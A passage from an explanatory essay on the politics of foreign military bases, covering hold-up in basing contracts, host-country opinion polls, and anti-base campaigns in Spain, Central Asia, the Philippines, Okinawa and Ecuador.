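After that the subject nearly disappeared from national politics. The share of Spaniards who wanted the bases gone fell from 48% in 1991 to 32% in 2002. In 2004 a new Socialist prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, pulled 1,300 Spanish troops out of Iraq but let the Americans keep using Rota and Morón for the war, although 74% of Spaniards had opposed such use in a 2002 poll. American officials had prepared for him to object and were surprised when he did not. His party had negotiated the 1988 agreement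 and did not want to attack it.

Spain is good evidence that a settled party system calms disputes over foreign bases. But institutions may not be the only reason the disputes eased, because Spain became less dependent on the United States at the same time. By 1986 it belonged to NATO and the European Community, and no longer needed Washington to vouch for it.

### Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan

The United States set up an air base at Karshi-Khanabad in Uzbekistan in October 2001 for the war in Afghanistan. Cooley reports that the United States paid $15 million for the airfield. In 2002 it also provided $120 million in equipment for the army, $82 million for the security services and $55 million in export credits, bringing the total to $272 million. President Islam Karimov promised democratic reforms but mostly ignored the promise. In July 2004 the State Department withdrew $18 million in aid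 because of human rights violations, but a month later the Defense Department awarded $21 million in weapons and military assistance, which gave Karimov reason to conclude that the base mattered more to the United States than his conduct did.

In May 2005 Uzbek forces fired on a crowd in the city of Andijan. Human rights groups estimated that 700 to 800 people died, while the official figure was 180. The United States eventually supported an international inquiry and, in July, a UN airlift of Uzbek refugees. President Karimov then gave the Americans 180 days to leave their base. A termination clause they had accepted allowed this, and no Uzbek court or parliament was likely to slow him down. He also needed the Americans less than before. Spruyt notes in *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America* (2009) that Russia had already offered him a security relationship with less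 interference in domestic affairs.

Kyrgyzstan, next door, hosted another American air base from 2001. Fees and business from the base accounted for 5 to 10% of the country's GDP, by Cooley's estimate, so its rulers had strong reasons both to keep it and to ask for more money. After protesters overthrew President Askar Akayev in March 2005, his successor, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, immediately questioned whether the Americans still needed to be there. In February 2009, with Russia offering more than $2 billion in loans and aid, Bakiyev announced that he would close the base. By June he had agreed to keep it under the name "transit centre", and the annual rent had risen from $17.4 million to $60 million. The Americans left in 2014.

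### Objections to the theory

Intense public anger does not always change a contract. In *Base Politics*, a review of Cooley's book, Aldrich (2009) recalls that 85,000 people protested in Okinawa in 1995 after three American servicemen abducted and raped a 12-year-old girl. Okinawa's governor refused to renew leases on land for the bases. Yet more than 48,000 American military personnel, relatives and civilians remained on the island when Aldrich wrote. Aldrich adds that the cable-car disaster at Cavalese did not affect the American presence in Italy. Both cases fit Cooley's prediction for settled democracies. They also show that stability can mean the national government keeps its promise to the guest country while one region bears most of the burden.

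A more serious difficulty is deciding which democracies count as settled. Cooley attributes the Turkish parliament's refusal in 2003 to the inexperience of a young democracy. But Turkey's Motherland Party had lost office in 1991 and returned to lead governments later that decade, so Turkey arguably passes the test that Cooley and Hopkin propose. Cooley can answer that the Turkish army had helped force out a government as recently as 1997, which suggests that Turkey's institutions were not settled. That is fair, but the theory explains much less if critics can classify a host only after seeing how it behaves.

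Blankenship's account, that hosts are reliable when they feel threatened, also competes with Cooley's. In 2026 Spain refused to let American planes use its bases for the war with Iran. It was a settled democracy both then and in 2004, so its institutions cannot explain the change. Cooley's theory is better at explaining whether a base stays than what the guest may do with it.

### Use rights and residual rights

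It is still odd that Kyrgyzstan could more than triple the rent it charged a superpower. In *Contracting States* (2009), Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt explain such results with the idea of incomplete contracts, which comes from the economics of the firm.

A complete contract says what each side must do in every situation that could arise. An incomplete contract leaves some matters to be settled later, usually because nobody can foresee them. A basing agreement from the 1950s, for example, could not have set rules for drones. Kawana suggests that wartime basing deals with a fixed purpose and end date are nearly complete, while most peacetime ones are incomplete.

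On this account, sovereignty over a site is a bundle of rights that states can divide. Use rights let their holder benefit from the site, for example by flying aircraft from it. Residual rights of control let their holder decide whatever the contract left open. In Spruyt's example, one country lets another exploit oil on its territory. If the land later proves useful as an airfield, the benefit goes to whichever country holds the residual rights.

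In most basing agreements, the guest gets use rights and the host keeps the residual rights, so the guest needs the host's consent again when the contract expires or something unexpected happens. Guantánamo is the main exception. The United States has in effect held the residual rights there since 1903, so it could turn a coaling station into a prison without paying Cuba anything more.

A company with this problem can buy its supplier. The economist Oliver Hart explains in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that when one firm buys another, the buyer's owner acquires the residual rights over both firms' assets. The equivalent for states is annexation, which is now illegal and usually far too expensive, so most guests have to accept the risk.

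Spruyt expects that with each renegotiation, the holder of residual rights will bargain hard and the contract will become more detailed. Spain fits both predictions. The arrangement should last as long as both sides gain from it or the host has no alternative partner.

### A worked example of hold-up

Hold-up is a host's ability to demand better terms once the guest has sunk money into a site it cannot cheaply leave. Suppose a site is worth 100 to the guest over its lifetime and costs 60 to build. An equally good site in another country would also cost 60 to build, and its lifetime rent is 10. Moving to the second site after building the first would add a delay cost of 10.

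| | Guest's gain if it stays here | Guest's gain if it goes elsewhere | Most it will pay here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before building | 100 − 60 − rent | 100 − 60 − 10 = 30 | 10 |
| After building | 100 − rent | 100 − 60 − 10 − 10 = 20 | 80 |

Before it builds, the guest faces the same construction cost of 60 at either site, so it will not pay more here than the other site's rent of 10. Once it has built here, if nothing can be moved, leaving would mean paying another 60 to build, 10 in rent and 10 for the delay. The guest would therefore pay up to 80 to stay.

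The host may get less than 80. If the site would otherwise earn it nothing and the two sides split the gain from agreeing equally, the rent is 40. At that rent, the guest makes 100 − 60 − 40 = 0 over the whole project, when it could have made 30 with a host that kept the rent at 10. A guest that expects this will build less, build elsewhere or not build at all, so hosts lose from hold-up too. The credible institutions in Cooley's theory are useful to a host because they let it bind itself to the agreed terms and attract projects it would otherwise lose.

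The result also depends on how much of the investment the guest can take with it. If the guest spent 40 of the 60 on equipment that it can move for free, the most it will pay to stay falls from 80 to 40. This is relevant to AI chips as well as radar sets.

Hosts sometimes want diplomatic support rather than money. In 1961 the Kennedy administration backed a UN resolution calling for reform in Angola, then a Portuguese colony. Portugal's dictator, António de Oliveira Salazar, threatened American access to bases in the Azores, and by early 1962 the United States had changed its position. Cooley reports that Portugal then left the status of the bases unsettled for the rest of the decade, so the threat remained.

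### What limits hold-up

A host that reopens one deal may find it harder to attract other guests or foreign investors. Concern for its reputation restrains a government that expects to be in office for years and wants other agreements, but does little to restrain a ruler who fears losing power soon.

Aid restrains the host more directly if the guest pays in instalments. In the example, a host that would lose aid worth 30 by raising the rent has to gain more than 30 for the demand to be worthwhile. Guests do withhold benefits. After Zapatero withdrew Spanish troops from Iraq in 2004, American officials froze a plan to move the Sixth Fleet from Naples to Rota, along with $150 million of investment there. Spain's decision in the 1980s to stop asking for aid made sense because it left the United States with less to withhold.

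A host's need for protection is probably the strongest limit on reopening the deal, because a government that badly wants foreign troops to stay cannot convincingly threaten to expel them. This limit weakens as the danger recedes. The Philippine Senate voted in 1991 to end the American lease at Subic Bay, as the Cold War was ending.

Alternative sites also help the guest, particularly if they already exist. With a spare base ready elsewhere, the guest in the example does not need to spend another 60, so the most it will pay to stay drops from 80 to 20. After Turkey's refusal in 2003, the United States used airfields and ports in Bulgaria and Romania. Technology can have a similar effect. Kawana notes that longer-range aircraft and intercontinental missiles made American bomber bases in North Africa less important. But losing one site makes the others more valuable to the guest. Cooley observed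 in 2005 that the eviction from Uzbekistan had made the Kyrgyz base more important to American planners, and the Kyrgyz government could see this too.

Rival guests help the host. If another power offers 50 for the site in the example, the host has no reason to accept less, so it and the current guest now bargain between 50 and 80. The current guest may pay more than 80 to keep its rival out. Miles and Blankenship (2016), in *Djibouti's First, But Will it Last?*, argue that competition among China, the United States and others is creating a dysfunctional market for bases.

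## What do host publics think of foreign bases?

Governments that host bases have to answer to their own voters. *A world more afraid* (Aris, 2026) reports that people in most countries wanted stronger alliances but were broadly sceptical of having American forces on their territory. The polling firm Nira Data surveyed 94,146 people in 98 countries for the annual Democracy Perception Index between 19 March and 21 April 2026, during the war with Iran.

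Opponents of US bases outnumbered supporters in 90 of 97 countries, according to *Poll finds broad global opposition to US military bases* (2026). Many of those countries have no US base, so people there were judging a hypothetical one. The scepticism is also older than the war. Responsible Statecraft (2022), the Quincy Institute's online magazine, described a survey in which 47% of people across nine countries saw American bases in their region as a threat to their independence. (China was one of the nine.)

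Results vary widely among countries that host American forces. Polskie Radio's *Poles stand alone in EU in supporting U.S. military bases* (2026) gives the Polish shares in the table below, and *Nobody supports US military bases like Poland* gives the South Korean ones. "Net" is the share in favour minus the share against, after rounding.

| Host, spring 2026 | For US bases | Against | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
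| Poland | 51% | 23% | +27 |
| South Korea | 41% | 27% | +14 |
| Japan | – | – | +2 |
| Romania | – | – | +2 |
| Germany | 30% | 39% | −9 |
| Britain | Close to Germany | Close to Germany | About −9 |
| Italy | About 18% | 51% | −33 |

South Korean support, at 41%, was a plurality, though some news reports called it a majority. German opponents were also a plurality, since about 31% of Germans had no clear view.

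Poland and South Korea, the hosts with the most support, each have a dangerous neighbour. Israel, which has no permanent US deployment but was at war with Iran, scored +21. This fits Blankenship's argument that threatened hosts are the reliable ones. Japan fits less well, because it is only just in favour despite having both China and North Korea nearby. A handful of countries that differ in many other ways can't prove the link, but judging by the spending figures below, threat explains the differences in support better than money does.

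### Has support moved?

Germany has the most useful earlier polls. In a July 2018 YouGov poll, 42% of Germans wanted American troops to leave, 37% wanted them to stay and 21% were undecided (The Washington Times, 2018). In August 2020, YouGov asked about a US plan to withdraw nearly 12,000 troops. DW's *Half of Germans support withdrawal of US troops* (2020) reports that 47% supported a reduction, but only one in four wanted all the troops to leave.

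The three questions differ, so small changes in the results mean little. At face value, German support fell by seven points from 2018 to 2026, opposition fell by three, and the undecided group grew by ten. That looks like a modest loss of support, with no sign of a growing movement to expel the Americans.

German opinion of the United States has fallen much further. In February 2026, 34% of Germans favoured close cooperation with the United States, down from 62% in 2020, according to an Allensbach Institute poll described in osna.fm's *Germany's Trust in the U.S. Falls 28 Points as Europeans Step Up*. Another German survey, reported in *Turning point* (Urbancik, 2026), suggests that trust in the United States as a NATO ally has dropped sharply. But 55% of respondents in the Allensbach poll said that Germany still depends on American military protection, which may be why support for the bases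 has fallen less than support for the United States.

The same gap exists in South Korea. In *How South Koreans view their relationship with the U.S.*, DeSilver (2026) reports that a majority of South Koreans now have an unfavourable opinion of the United States, for the first time in over 20 years of Pew Research Center polling. Yet only 27% oppose its bases. If both polls are right, at least 23% of South Koreans dislike the United States without opposing the bases. Worldwide, the net perception of the United States in the Democracy Perception Index fell from +22% to −16% in two years, below Russia's, according to Calero (2026). Polls about America's image are therefore a poor guide to public opinion of its bases.

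The United States has not rewarded its most supportive hosts. *US orders withdrawal of 5,000 troops from Germany* (2026) reports that in early May 2026, less than two weeks after the survey ended, it ordered 5,000 of its roughly 39,000 troops in Germany to leave. It reportedly did so because the German government had criticised the war with Iran. That same month, the Pentagon cancelled the deployment of a 4,000-strong armoured brigade to Europe, which would have sent thousands of soldiers through Poland.

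### Contact and money

In *Outside the Wire*, Allen, Flynn and colleagues (2020) studied why some people in a host country support foreign bases and others oppose them. They surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of 14 host countries between September and November 2018. The countries were Australia, Belgium, Germany, Italy, Japan, Kuwait, the Netherlands, the Philippines, Poland, Portugal, South Korea, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The samples roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and income.

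The main question asked for people's opinion of the presence of American military forces in their country. The researchers sorted the answers into positive, negative, neutral and "don't know". They also asked about four kinds of exposure:

- personal contact with a member of the American military in the country;
- contact through a close friend or family member;
- a personal economic benefit, such as a job on a base, a job with one of its contractors or work in a business that often serves American troops;
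- a similar benefit to a close friend or family member.

The questions about benefits came after the questions about opinions, so that people would not be thinking about the money when they judged the troops.

Allen and colleagues expected all four kinds of exposure to improve opinions, because contact should weaken stereotypes and people who gain from a base should think better of it. An American official at a US Army base in Germany told them that she includes the recycling facilities in her tours for local councillors because Germans think Americans don't sort their trash.

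The statistical model covers 12,287 people and compares each type of answer with a neutral one. The coefficient for personal contact on positive answers is 0.578, so contact multiplies the odds of a positive rather than a neutral answer by about 1.8 (e^0.578). The model controls for the other three exposures, along with age, gender, income, education, religion, political views and several features of the country.

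Odds are hard to picture, so the next table applies the coefficients to an invented group. Suppose that 30% of people with no exposure are positive about the troops, 40% are neutral, 25% are negative and 5% don't know. The last three columns show what the model implies for otherwise similar people with one kind of exposure. The remaining people in each group don't know.

| Exposure | Coefficient, positive | Coefficient, negative | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
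|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Personal contact | 0.578 | 0.255 | 42% | 31% | 25% |
| Friend's or relative's contact | 0.210 | 0.158* | 34% | 37% | 27% |
| Personal benefit | −0.093* | −0.439 | 32% | 46% | 19% |
| Friend's or relative's benefit | 0.538 | −0.464 | 47% | 36% | 14% |

An asterisk marks a coefficient that is not clearly different from zero, because its 95% credible interval (the range that very probably contains the true value) includes zero.

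Personal contact mainly turns people with no strong opinion into supporters. It raises the odds of both positive and negative answers relative to neutral ones, but in the example the negative share stays at 25%. The odds of a negative answer rise only because fewer people answer neutrally. Allen and colleagues estimate that contact raises the probability of a positive answer by roughly 15%, slightly more than the 12 points in the example.

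Opinion of foreign bases is most favourable among people with a friend or relative who has benefited from them. These people give more positive answers and fewer negative ones. Benefiting personally makes people less hostile but doesn't clearly make them supporters. In Germany and Japan, the most common answer among people who had personally benefited was neutral.

Surprisingly, a friend's job on the base does more to improve people's opinion than a job of their own. Allen and colleagues suggest that direct dealings with foreigners can cause anxiety, which people avoid when they only hear about the benefit. The result may instead reflect the difficulty of separating the two effects, since most people who earn money from a base probably also know others who do. The model can separate them only with data from people who report one kind of benefit without the other, and it is unusual to work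 on a base but know nobody else who gains from it.

Exposure did less for the American government's reputation, and personal contact had no clear effect on opinions of the government. In nearly half the countries, the most common opinion of it among people who reported no contact or benefit was "very unfavourable". In South Korea, disliking the American government does not lead most people to oppose the bases.

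These effects are too small to decide national opinion, because a clear majority of the people in the survey had never had direct contact with American troops. If a fifth of a country's people have such contact, and it makes each of them 12 points more likely to be positive, national support rises by only 2.4 points. Benefits face the same limit. (A data centre employs far fewer people than a base, so fewer still would have a friend or relative who gains from it.)

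Comparisons between countries also suggest that money is not the main explanation. Of the 13 countries for which Allen and colleagues had figures, the US budgeted the most for its presence in Germany in 2020, at $8.1 billion, and the least for Poland, at $23 million. Yet Poland is the most supportive host in the 2026 poll, while Germany is on balance opposed. Money may well still improve the opinion of the people who receive it.

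### Does contact cause the goodwill?

Allen and colleagues did not assign people's exposure to bases at random, so their results are correlations. People who already like Americans may go to the bars where soldiers drink, and people who dislike the base may refuse to work there. In those cases, people's opinions would affect their exposure rather than result from it.

The researchers acknowledge this problem and offer three replies. First, people with complaints also seek out the Americans. A US official in Germany described bar fights between soldiers and people who confront them over American wars, and residents of Lakenheath, an English village near a US Air Force base, can raise complaints with its commander at parish council meetings. Second, some contact is unavoidable in a place as small as Lakenheath, because nearly everyone uses the same supermarket. Third, having a friend who has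 had contact with the Americans is also associated with positive opinions, and people can't easily control whom their friends meet.

The reply about friends is weakened by people's tendency to have friends who think as they do. Someone who likes Americans probably has friends who also like them and are readier to meet them. The coefficient for a friend's contact is also small, and its credible interval only just excludes zero, at 0.031. The point about small places is stronger, because a villager who meets airmen in the supermarket has not chosen to. But people who could not stand the aircraft noise may have moved away, and most people in a national sample don't live next to a base.

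The model controls for whether people think American influence on their country is good or bad, which makes the result harder to interpret. This accounts for some of the self-selection, since that view partly reflects what people thought of Americans before they met any. But contact may also change that view, in which case controlling for it removes part of the effect being measured. Allen and colleagues report that the results hold when they leave out the variables that might stand in for ideology, which eases this concern but does not rule out self-selection.

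The choice of countries probably makes the results more favorable to American forces. Allen and colleagues left out countries where American forces were fighting, so the results don't apply to Iraq or Afghanistan. All 14 countries still had American personnel, so the data exclude any country where relations had gone badly enough to drive the Americans out. The survey covers only American forces, so it is weak evidence of how publics would treat Chinese ones. The US Army helped pay for the research, which is a reason to examine the methods closely, though the Army would not have wanted some of the results, such as the low opinion of the American government.

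The 2018 survey also predates the recent quarrels between the United States and its allies. Among people in Italy and Britain who had had no contact with the troops, the most common opinion of them was neutral or somewhat favourable. Turkey was the only one of the 14 countries where the most common opinion in this group was hostile. In 2026 opponents outnumbered supporters in Italy and Britain. Opinion may really have declined, but the 2018 and 2026 questions were worded differently, which can produce such a gap even if nobody changed their mind. In Japan, where the 2018 answers were similar to those in Italy and Britain, opinion in 2026 was evenly divided.

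The survey's age matters most for the Gulf. Kuwait was the only Gulf state in the sample, and its people were among the friendliest towards the United States. Since then, Iran has struck American bases across the region. Teraoka and colleagues report that the war has raised concerns that hosting American forces exposes Gulf Arab states to Iranian retaliation without protecting them well enough. The Trump administration has also called on these states to pay for American help protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

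The 2026 index gives only indirect evidence on Gulf opinion. People across the Middle East and North Africa agreed more with Iran than with the United States about the war, but that region includes Algeria and Tunisia, which are far from the Gulf bases and whose publics were among the most pro-Iranian in the world. Kuwait had one of the largest increases in support for higher defence spending, which might mean that Kuwaitis want more protection of every kind, including American, or that they have less faith in the Americans. Either way, the friendly answers of 2018 are a poor guide to current opinion there.

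### Crime, missions and location

The average effect of contact combines good and bad experiences. *Outside the Wire* argues that everyday meetings are far more common than crimes and so should matter more to opinion. The same team's later book, *Beyond the Wire* (2023), gives more weight to the harm. It concludes that crime, pollution and controversial missions can turn local people against a deployment, and examines how experiences of crime and contact relate to joining protests.

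The book also advises the US military not to respond to trouble by keeping its troops away from local people, because everyday meetings create much of the goodwill. This advice depends on contact causing the goodwill. If people who are already friendly seek out soldiers instead, the United States would lose less support by confining its troops to base, and doing so would still prevent some crimes. Local shops and bars would lose customers in either case, so the benefits to friends and relatives would shrink too.

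Whether a public accepts controversial missions is a question of consent to how the bases are used. A German peace activist told Allen and colleagues that American drone operations in Germany had increased opposition to the bases. But their main survey question covered only the presence of American forces, so the answers are evidence only of consent to that presence.

National surveys can also hide the burden on the places where bases are concentrated. *Revisiting Negative Externalities of U.S. Military Bases* (2022), which examines Okinawa, argues that Allen and colleagues disregard this concentration. The criticism is a little unfair, because their model includes whether a person's region has a US facility and how much the US military spends on construction there and nearby. But a region can be large, and a yes-or-no measure doesn't distinguish a region with a single small site from one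 with many runways.

A survey experiment can test the effect of location directly, because the researchers decide what each person reads. In *Poland Paper*, Allen, Flynn and colleagues ran one about a possible increase in American troops in Poland. People with the strongest views stayed supportive whatever context the researchers gave them. "Swing supporters", who had weaker opinions of the US military, could change their views depending on where they expected the new troops to go.

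This is better evidence of cause and effect than the 14-country survey, but it covers only what people say about a hypothetical deployment, and only in Poland, the host where American troops are easiest to justify. Location probably matters more in a country such as Germany, where support is lower and nearly a third of the public has no clear view of the bases.

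## When does local opposition succeed?

Most campaigns against foreign bases fail to close them. The political scientist Andrew Yeo compared campaigns in the Philippines, Ecuador, Okinawa, Italy and South Korea to find out why a few succeed. He concluded that the outcome depends mostly on whether the ministers, legislators and officials who make the host's security policy agree that the alliance with the United States is vital. Protesters have a real chance when these elites are divided, but even huge protests change little when the elites agree.

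Yeo calls that agreement a "security consensus". In *Activists, Alliances, and the Future of U.S. Basing Strategy* (2011), the last chapter of his book on the five campaigns, he explains that a weak consensus gives activists allies inside the state. Activists can work with senators or ministers who already doubt the bases' value and offer them a different idea of what national security requires. He found a weak consensus in the Philippines and Ecuador, where U.S. forces left, and a strong one in Japan, Italy and South Korea, where they stayed.

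### The Philippines in 1991

The agreement for US bases in the Philippines was due to expire in September 1991. Under the 1987 constitution, the bases could stay after that only if the senate approved a new treaty. President Corazon Aquino's government negotiated one that would have kept the Americans at Subic Bay for another ten years, and she led a march to the senate in support of it. On 16 September the senators voted 12 to 11 against the treaty, and the US Navy left Subic the following year.

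The vote was less close than it looks, because the treaty needed two-thirds of the senate, or 16 of 24 votes, and fell five short. Its opponents needed only about a third of the senators to block it.

Opponents of the US bases in the Philippines had help from existing doubts within the elite. *The 'Security Consensus' and the US Military in Japan and Asia* (Ng 2015), a review of Yeo's book, mentions national politicians who opposed the bases and government-sanctioned studies of how to develop the land commercially. But the Cold War was also ending, and in June 1991 Mount Pinatubo erupted and covered Clark Air Base in ash, after which the Americans gave up the base. The Philippines was also a new democracy, and Cooley's theory of regime change and contracts would predict trouble there anyway.

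Later events support Yeo. In the late 1990s, as Filipino leaders became more worried about outside threats, the consensus recovered and the country made a new agreement on visiting American forces. Joseph Estrada, who had voted against the bases as a senator in 1991, got the agreement through the senate as president in 1999.

The senate may not have spoken for most Filipinos. After the vote, Aquino proposed a referendum to overturn it, presumably because she thought she could win, but she soon dropped the idea.

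### Okinawa, 1995 to 2026

In Okinawa, the protests that followed the 1995 rape of a 12-year-old girl by American servicemen led to a concession. In 1996 the Japanese and American governments agreed to close Futenma, a Marine Corps air station in the middle of the city of Ginowan, once a replacement was ready. But they planned to build the replacement in Okinawa too, and eventually chose Henoko, on the coast of the city of Nago, where the runways would be built on land reclaimed from the sea.

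Okinawans have voted on the bases several times. In a nonbinding prefectural referendum in September 1996, 89% voted for fewer bases and a revised status-of-forces agreement. In another nonbinding vote in December 1997, Nago's voters narrowly rejected the new airfield, but their mayor accepted it three days later and resigned.

The campaign came closest to winning in 2009, when Yukio Hatoyama became prime minister after promising to move Futenma out of the prefecture. His government considered Tokunoshima, a small island to the north, where about 15,000 people protested. Hatoyama gave up in May 2010 and resigned in June. Yeo argues that the campaign failed because the change of government had not given activists much more access to the officials who make basing policy.

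In December 2013 Okinawa's governor, Hirokazu Nakaima, approved the reclamation. He had earlier called for Futenma to leave Okinawa, but Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had just promised the prefecture at least 300 billion yen a year in development funds. Voters replaced Nakaima with Takeshi Onaga in 2014 and elected Denny Tamaki in 2018. Both new governors opposed the project and fought Tokyo in court, but lost.

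Construction was already under way when Okinawa held another referendum in February 2019. More than 70% of voters rejected the reclamation, on a turnout of 52.48%, according to *The Micro-Foundations of Japan's Base Politics* (Kubo, 2021). The governor was obliged to respect the result, but Tokyo had no obligation to act on it, and the work continued. Part of the seabed turned out to be soft, so the design had to change. When Governor Tamaki refused to approve the change, the national government approved it in his place in December 2023.

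Tamaki lost the governorship on 13 September 2026 to Genta Koja, who supports the Henoko plan. Koja won by 423,124 votes to 276,060, according to 春夏冬's *沖縄県知事選、無所属新人の古謝玄太氏が初当選* (2026). The Japanese government said the next day that it would press ahead with the plan. Masaaki Gabe, an Okinawan academic quoted in AsiaOne's *Okinawa election win may give Tokyo freer hand on military build-up* (2026), expects Koja to open civilian airports and ports to military use as well.

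The election is weak evidence that Okinawans now accept Henoko. Rising prices dominated the campaign, according to AsiaOne, and Akahata, the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, which backed Tamaki, insists that opposition remains clear. In the 2019 referendum, 434,273 people voted against the reclamation, more than voted for Koja. Some of them may have changed their minds, and others may have decided that voting against a half-built airfield was pointless.

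Yeo predicted in 2011 that, if the consensus lasted, Tokyo would move most of Futenma's functions to another site within Okinawa, and Tokyo is now building that site. Ng raises the most serious objection to Yeo's theory, which is that a consensus is difficult to measure separately from the policies it is supposed to explain. If a government's refusal to close a base counts as evidence of a strong consensus, the argument is circular. Yeo's correct prediction partly answers this objection because he made it years in advance.

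Ng also objects that Yeo judges campaigns by the agreements governments sign and mostly neglects what happens afterwards. Okinawa's campaign never changed the decision to build at Henoko, but it helped delay an agreement between two of the region's most powerful states. Thirty years after the promise to close Futenma, the base is still open. The delay is a partial success for people who want to protect the bay at Henoko, but it means decades more noise for people who live beside Futenma's runway.

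### A national majority and a local minority

A government can lose every vote in Okinawa and still win national elections comfortably, because the prefecture has only a little over 1% of Japan's population and four of the 289 single-member seats in the lower house. If 72% of Okinawans opposed a base and nobody else in Japan did, national opposition would be below 1%.

The burden has become more concentrated, even though the bases have shrunk. Kubo gives the area of American facilities in 1972, when Okinawa returned to Japanese rule, and in 2017.

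| | 1972 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okinawa | 278 km² | 186 km² | −33% |
| Rest of Japan | 196 km² | 77 km² | −61% |
| Okinawa's share | 59% | 71% | +12 points |

People elsewhere in Japan know that Okinawa's base burden is unequal. Kubo compared surveys of the Japanese public with surveys of elites, including politicians, officials and business leaders. Both groups rated the base burden as the most unequal of the issues surveyed. Yet 26.4% of the public in 2018, and 28.0% of the elites, thought that Okinawa carried too much but that this was unavoidable given its strategic importance.

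Support for the alliance with the United States predicted that acceptance most consistently, even among people with no party loyalty. This fits Yeo's account and extends it from elites to ordinary voters. The evidence is limited, since at most about a quarter of the elites replied to any survey with a known response rate, and the phrase about strategic importance may have made people more likely to agree. Still, the finding suggests that publicising the inequality will not be enough to end it, because many people who accept the arrangement already know it is unfair.

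Okinawans are divided. In a survey just before the 2019 referendum, 95% said the bases caused some kind of problem, but 35% agreed that their concentration in Okinawa was unavoidable, while 48% disagreed.

Moving the marines is also politically harder than leaving them where they are. Most Japanese voters gain a little from the alliance wherever the marines are based, but any new site gives the people who live there a strong reason to object, as Hatoyama found on Tokunoshima.

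### Which arguments persuade the neighbours?

Activists cannot assume that people who live near a base will agree with them. Kim and Boas (2020), in *Activist Disconnect*, interviewed anti-base activists in South Korea and Japan about their methods. They then tested those methods in an online survey experiment, giving different residents of communities that host American bases different information about their local base.

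| Message | Effect on residents' views |
|---|---|
| Practical reasons to oppose the base | Among the most persuasive |
| Concrete information about how the base, or its expansion, affects daily life | Among the most persuasive |
| Serious crimes by American service members | Small and mostly not statistically significant |
| Ideological or nationalist appeals | No effect, or more support for the base |
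| The local government's opposition to the base | No effect, or more support for the base |

The weak result for crime is surprising after what happened in 1995. One possible reason is that residents already know about the worst cases, so they learn nothing new from a reminder. Another is that the experiment measured opinions, while a crime may do more to bring existing opponents onto the streets than to create new ones. Activists may need different messages to draw a large march than to convert their neighbours.

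The findings about practical arguments match experience in Seoul, where the only campaign against the American base at Yongsan to win broad public support was about the environment. They also help explain why opposition stays local. National groups in South Korea formed a coalition in 1997 to demand that the bases be returned and sovereignty restored, but most campaigns kept focusing on regional issues, according to Foreign Policy in Focus' *Anti-Base Movements in South Korea*.

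Politicians can influence a local vote by changing the options on the ballot. Organisers of the 2019 Okinawan referendum collected 92,848 signatures for a vote with two options, "Agree" and "Disagree". Five municipalities whose mayors favoured the ruling Liberal Democratic Party were reluctant to take part and complained, among other things, that two options were too few. They took part after the prefectural assembly added "Neither".

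Kubo tested the effect of that change by surveying 1,024 Okinawans just before the referendum and 910 of them again afterwards. Kubo randomly assigned each person one of four versions of the question. Some versions mentioned that Henoko would replace Futenma, and some included "Neither" as an option.

Mentioning Futenma made no detectable difference. This is unfavorable for Tokyo, whose main argument to Okinawans is that Henoko will let it close a dangerous base, though most of them had presumably heard that argument many times. Adding a "Neither" option had a larger effect. Before the vote, it lowered both "Agree" and "Disagree" by 10 to 15 percentage points. Among people certain to vote, it lowered only "Disagree", by roughly 5 to 20 points. Kubo explains that construction had already begun, so "Neither" was in effect a vote to let it continue.

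The range is wide because the groups were small. The new option did not prevent the government's defeat in the actual vote, though it could have in a closer contest.

### Ecuador's national vote

Ecuador decided the future of the American base at Manta at the national level. Rafael Correa won the presidency in 2006 after promising not to renew the lease, and voters approved a new constitution in 2008 that banned foreign bases. The Americans left in 2009, when the lease ran out. Yeo counts this as a success for activists who had allies in the elite, but since the president already agreed with them, it is hard to tell how much the activists contributed.

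Ecuador's ban on foreign military bases was one of 444 articles in the 2008 constitution, so the referendum approving the constitution was weak evidence of voters' views on bases. In November 2025 Ecuadorians voted on the ban separately, and 60.82% chose to keep it.

The result has at least two possible explanations. One is that voters objected to foreign forces on their soil, perhaps more so because the United States was then bombing alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Prensa Latina's *Ecuador says No to Noboa, military bases, and Constituent Assembly* (2025) reports that the US homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had toured sites in Ecuador with President Noboa the week before. Her visit may have made the prospect of foreign forces more real. Another explanation is that voters were punishing Noboa. He had won re-election in April, but in September he ended a diesel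 subsidy, and Indigenous organisations responded with a month-long strike.

The other three questions help separate these explanations. International IDEA's *Ecuadorians vote ‘no’ in referendum and popular consultation* (2025) reports that 58.3% voted against ending public funding for parties and 53.7% against cutting the number of legislators. Voters in most countries would probably like these proposals, which would take money and jobs from politicians, so their defeat suggests that many people were voting against Noboa. The No share on bases was seven points higher than on the legislature, so some voters probably did object to bases specifically. But Euronews (2025) reports that about six in ten also rejected an assembly to write a new constitution, so bases were not uniquely unpopular.

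A binding national vote lets opponents win by persuading voters rather than elites. In Yeo's theory, activists need sympathetic elites because elites make the decision. In Ecuador, a majority of the legislature had backed the change, and opponents defeated it without converting any of those members. Okinawa's referendums could not bypass elites in this way because they were local and only advisory.

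### Closure, relocation, compensation or no change

In both countries where opponents closed bases, the agreement was about to expire. The Americans would have to leave unless a new deal was reached, so opponents only had to block one. Japan's security treaty with the United States continues until one side gives notice, so opponents there need a government willing to end it.

| Case | Elites on the alliance | If nobody acts | Outcome |
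|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 1991 | Divided | Agreement expires | Closure |
| Manta, Ecuador, 2009 | Divided | Lease expires | Closure |
| Futenma, Japan, since 1996 | Mostly united | Base stays | Relocation within Okinawa, unfinished |
| Yongsan, South Korea, from 2004 | Mostly united | Base stays | Relocation to Pyeongtaek, with compensation |
| Vicenza, Italy, 2007 | Mostly united | Base stays | No concession: the base expanded |

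Elites were divided and the agreement had an expiry date in every closure, so these five cases, most of which Yeo used to build his theory, cannot show which factor matters more. An expiry date probably makes a division more useful to opponents, since a few doubtful senators can block a treaty far more easily than cancel one already in force.

Governments tend to offer relocation when they want to keep the alliance but a site has become too politically damaging. This moves the problem to another community, and whether the move succeeds depends partly on that community's legal powers. Research from the East-West Center on Pyeongtaek and Okinawa attributes South Korea's faster progress to the roles of central and local governments. South Korea's government took the farmland it needed near Pyeongtaek and removed the villagers who refused to leave. In Okinawa, reclamation required the governor's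 approval, which let hostile governors obstruct the work for years.

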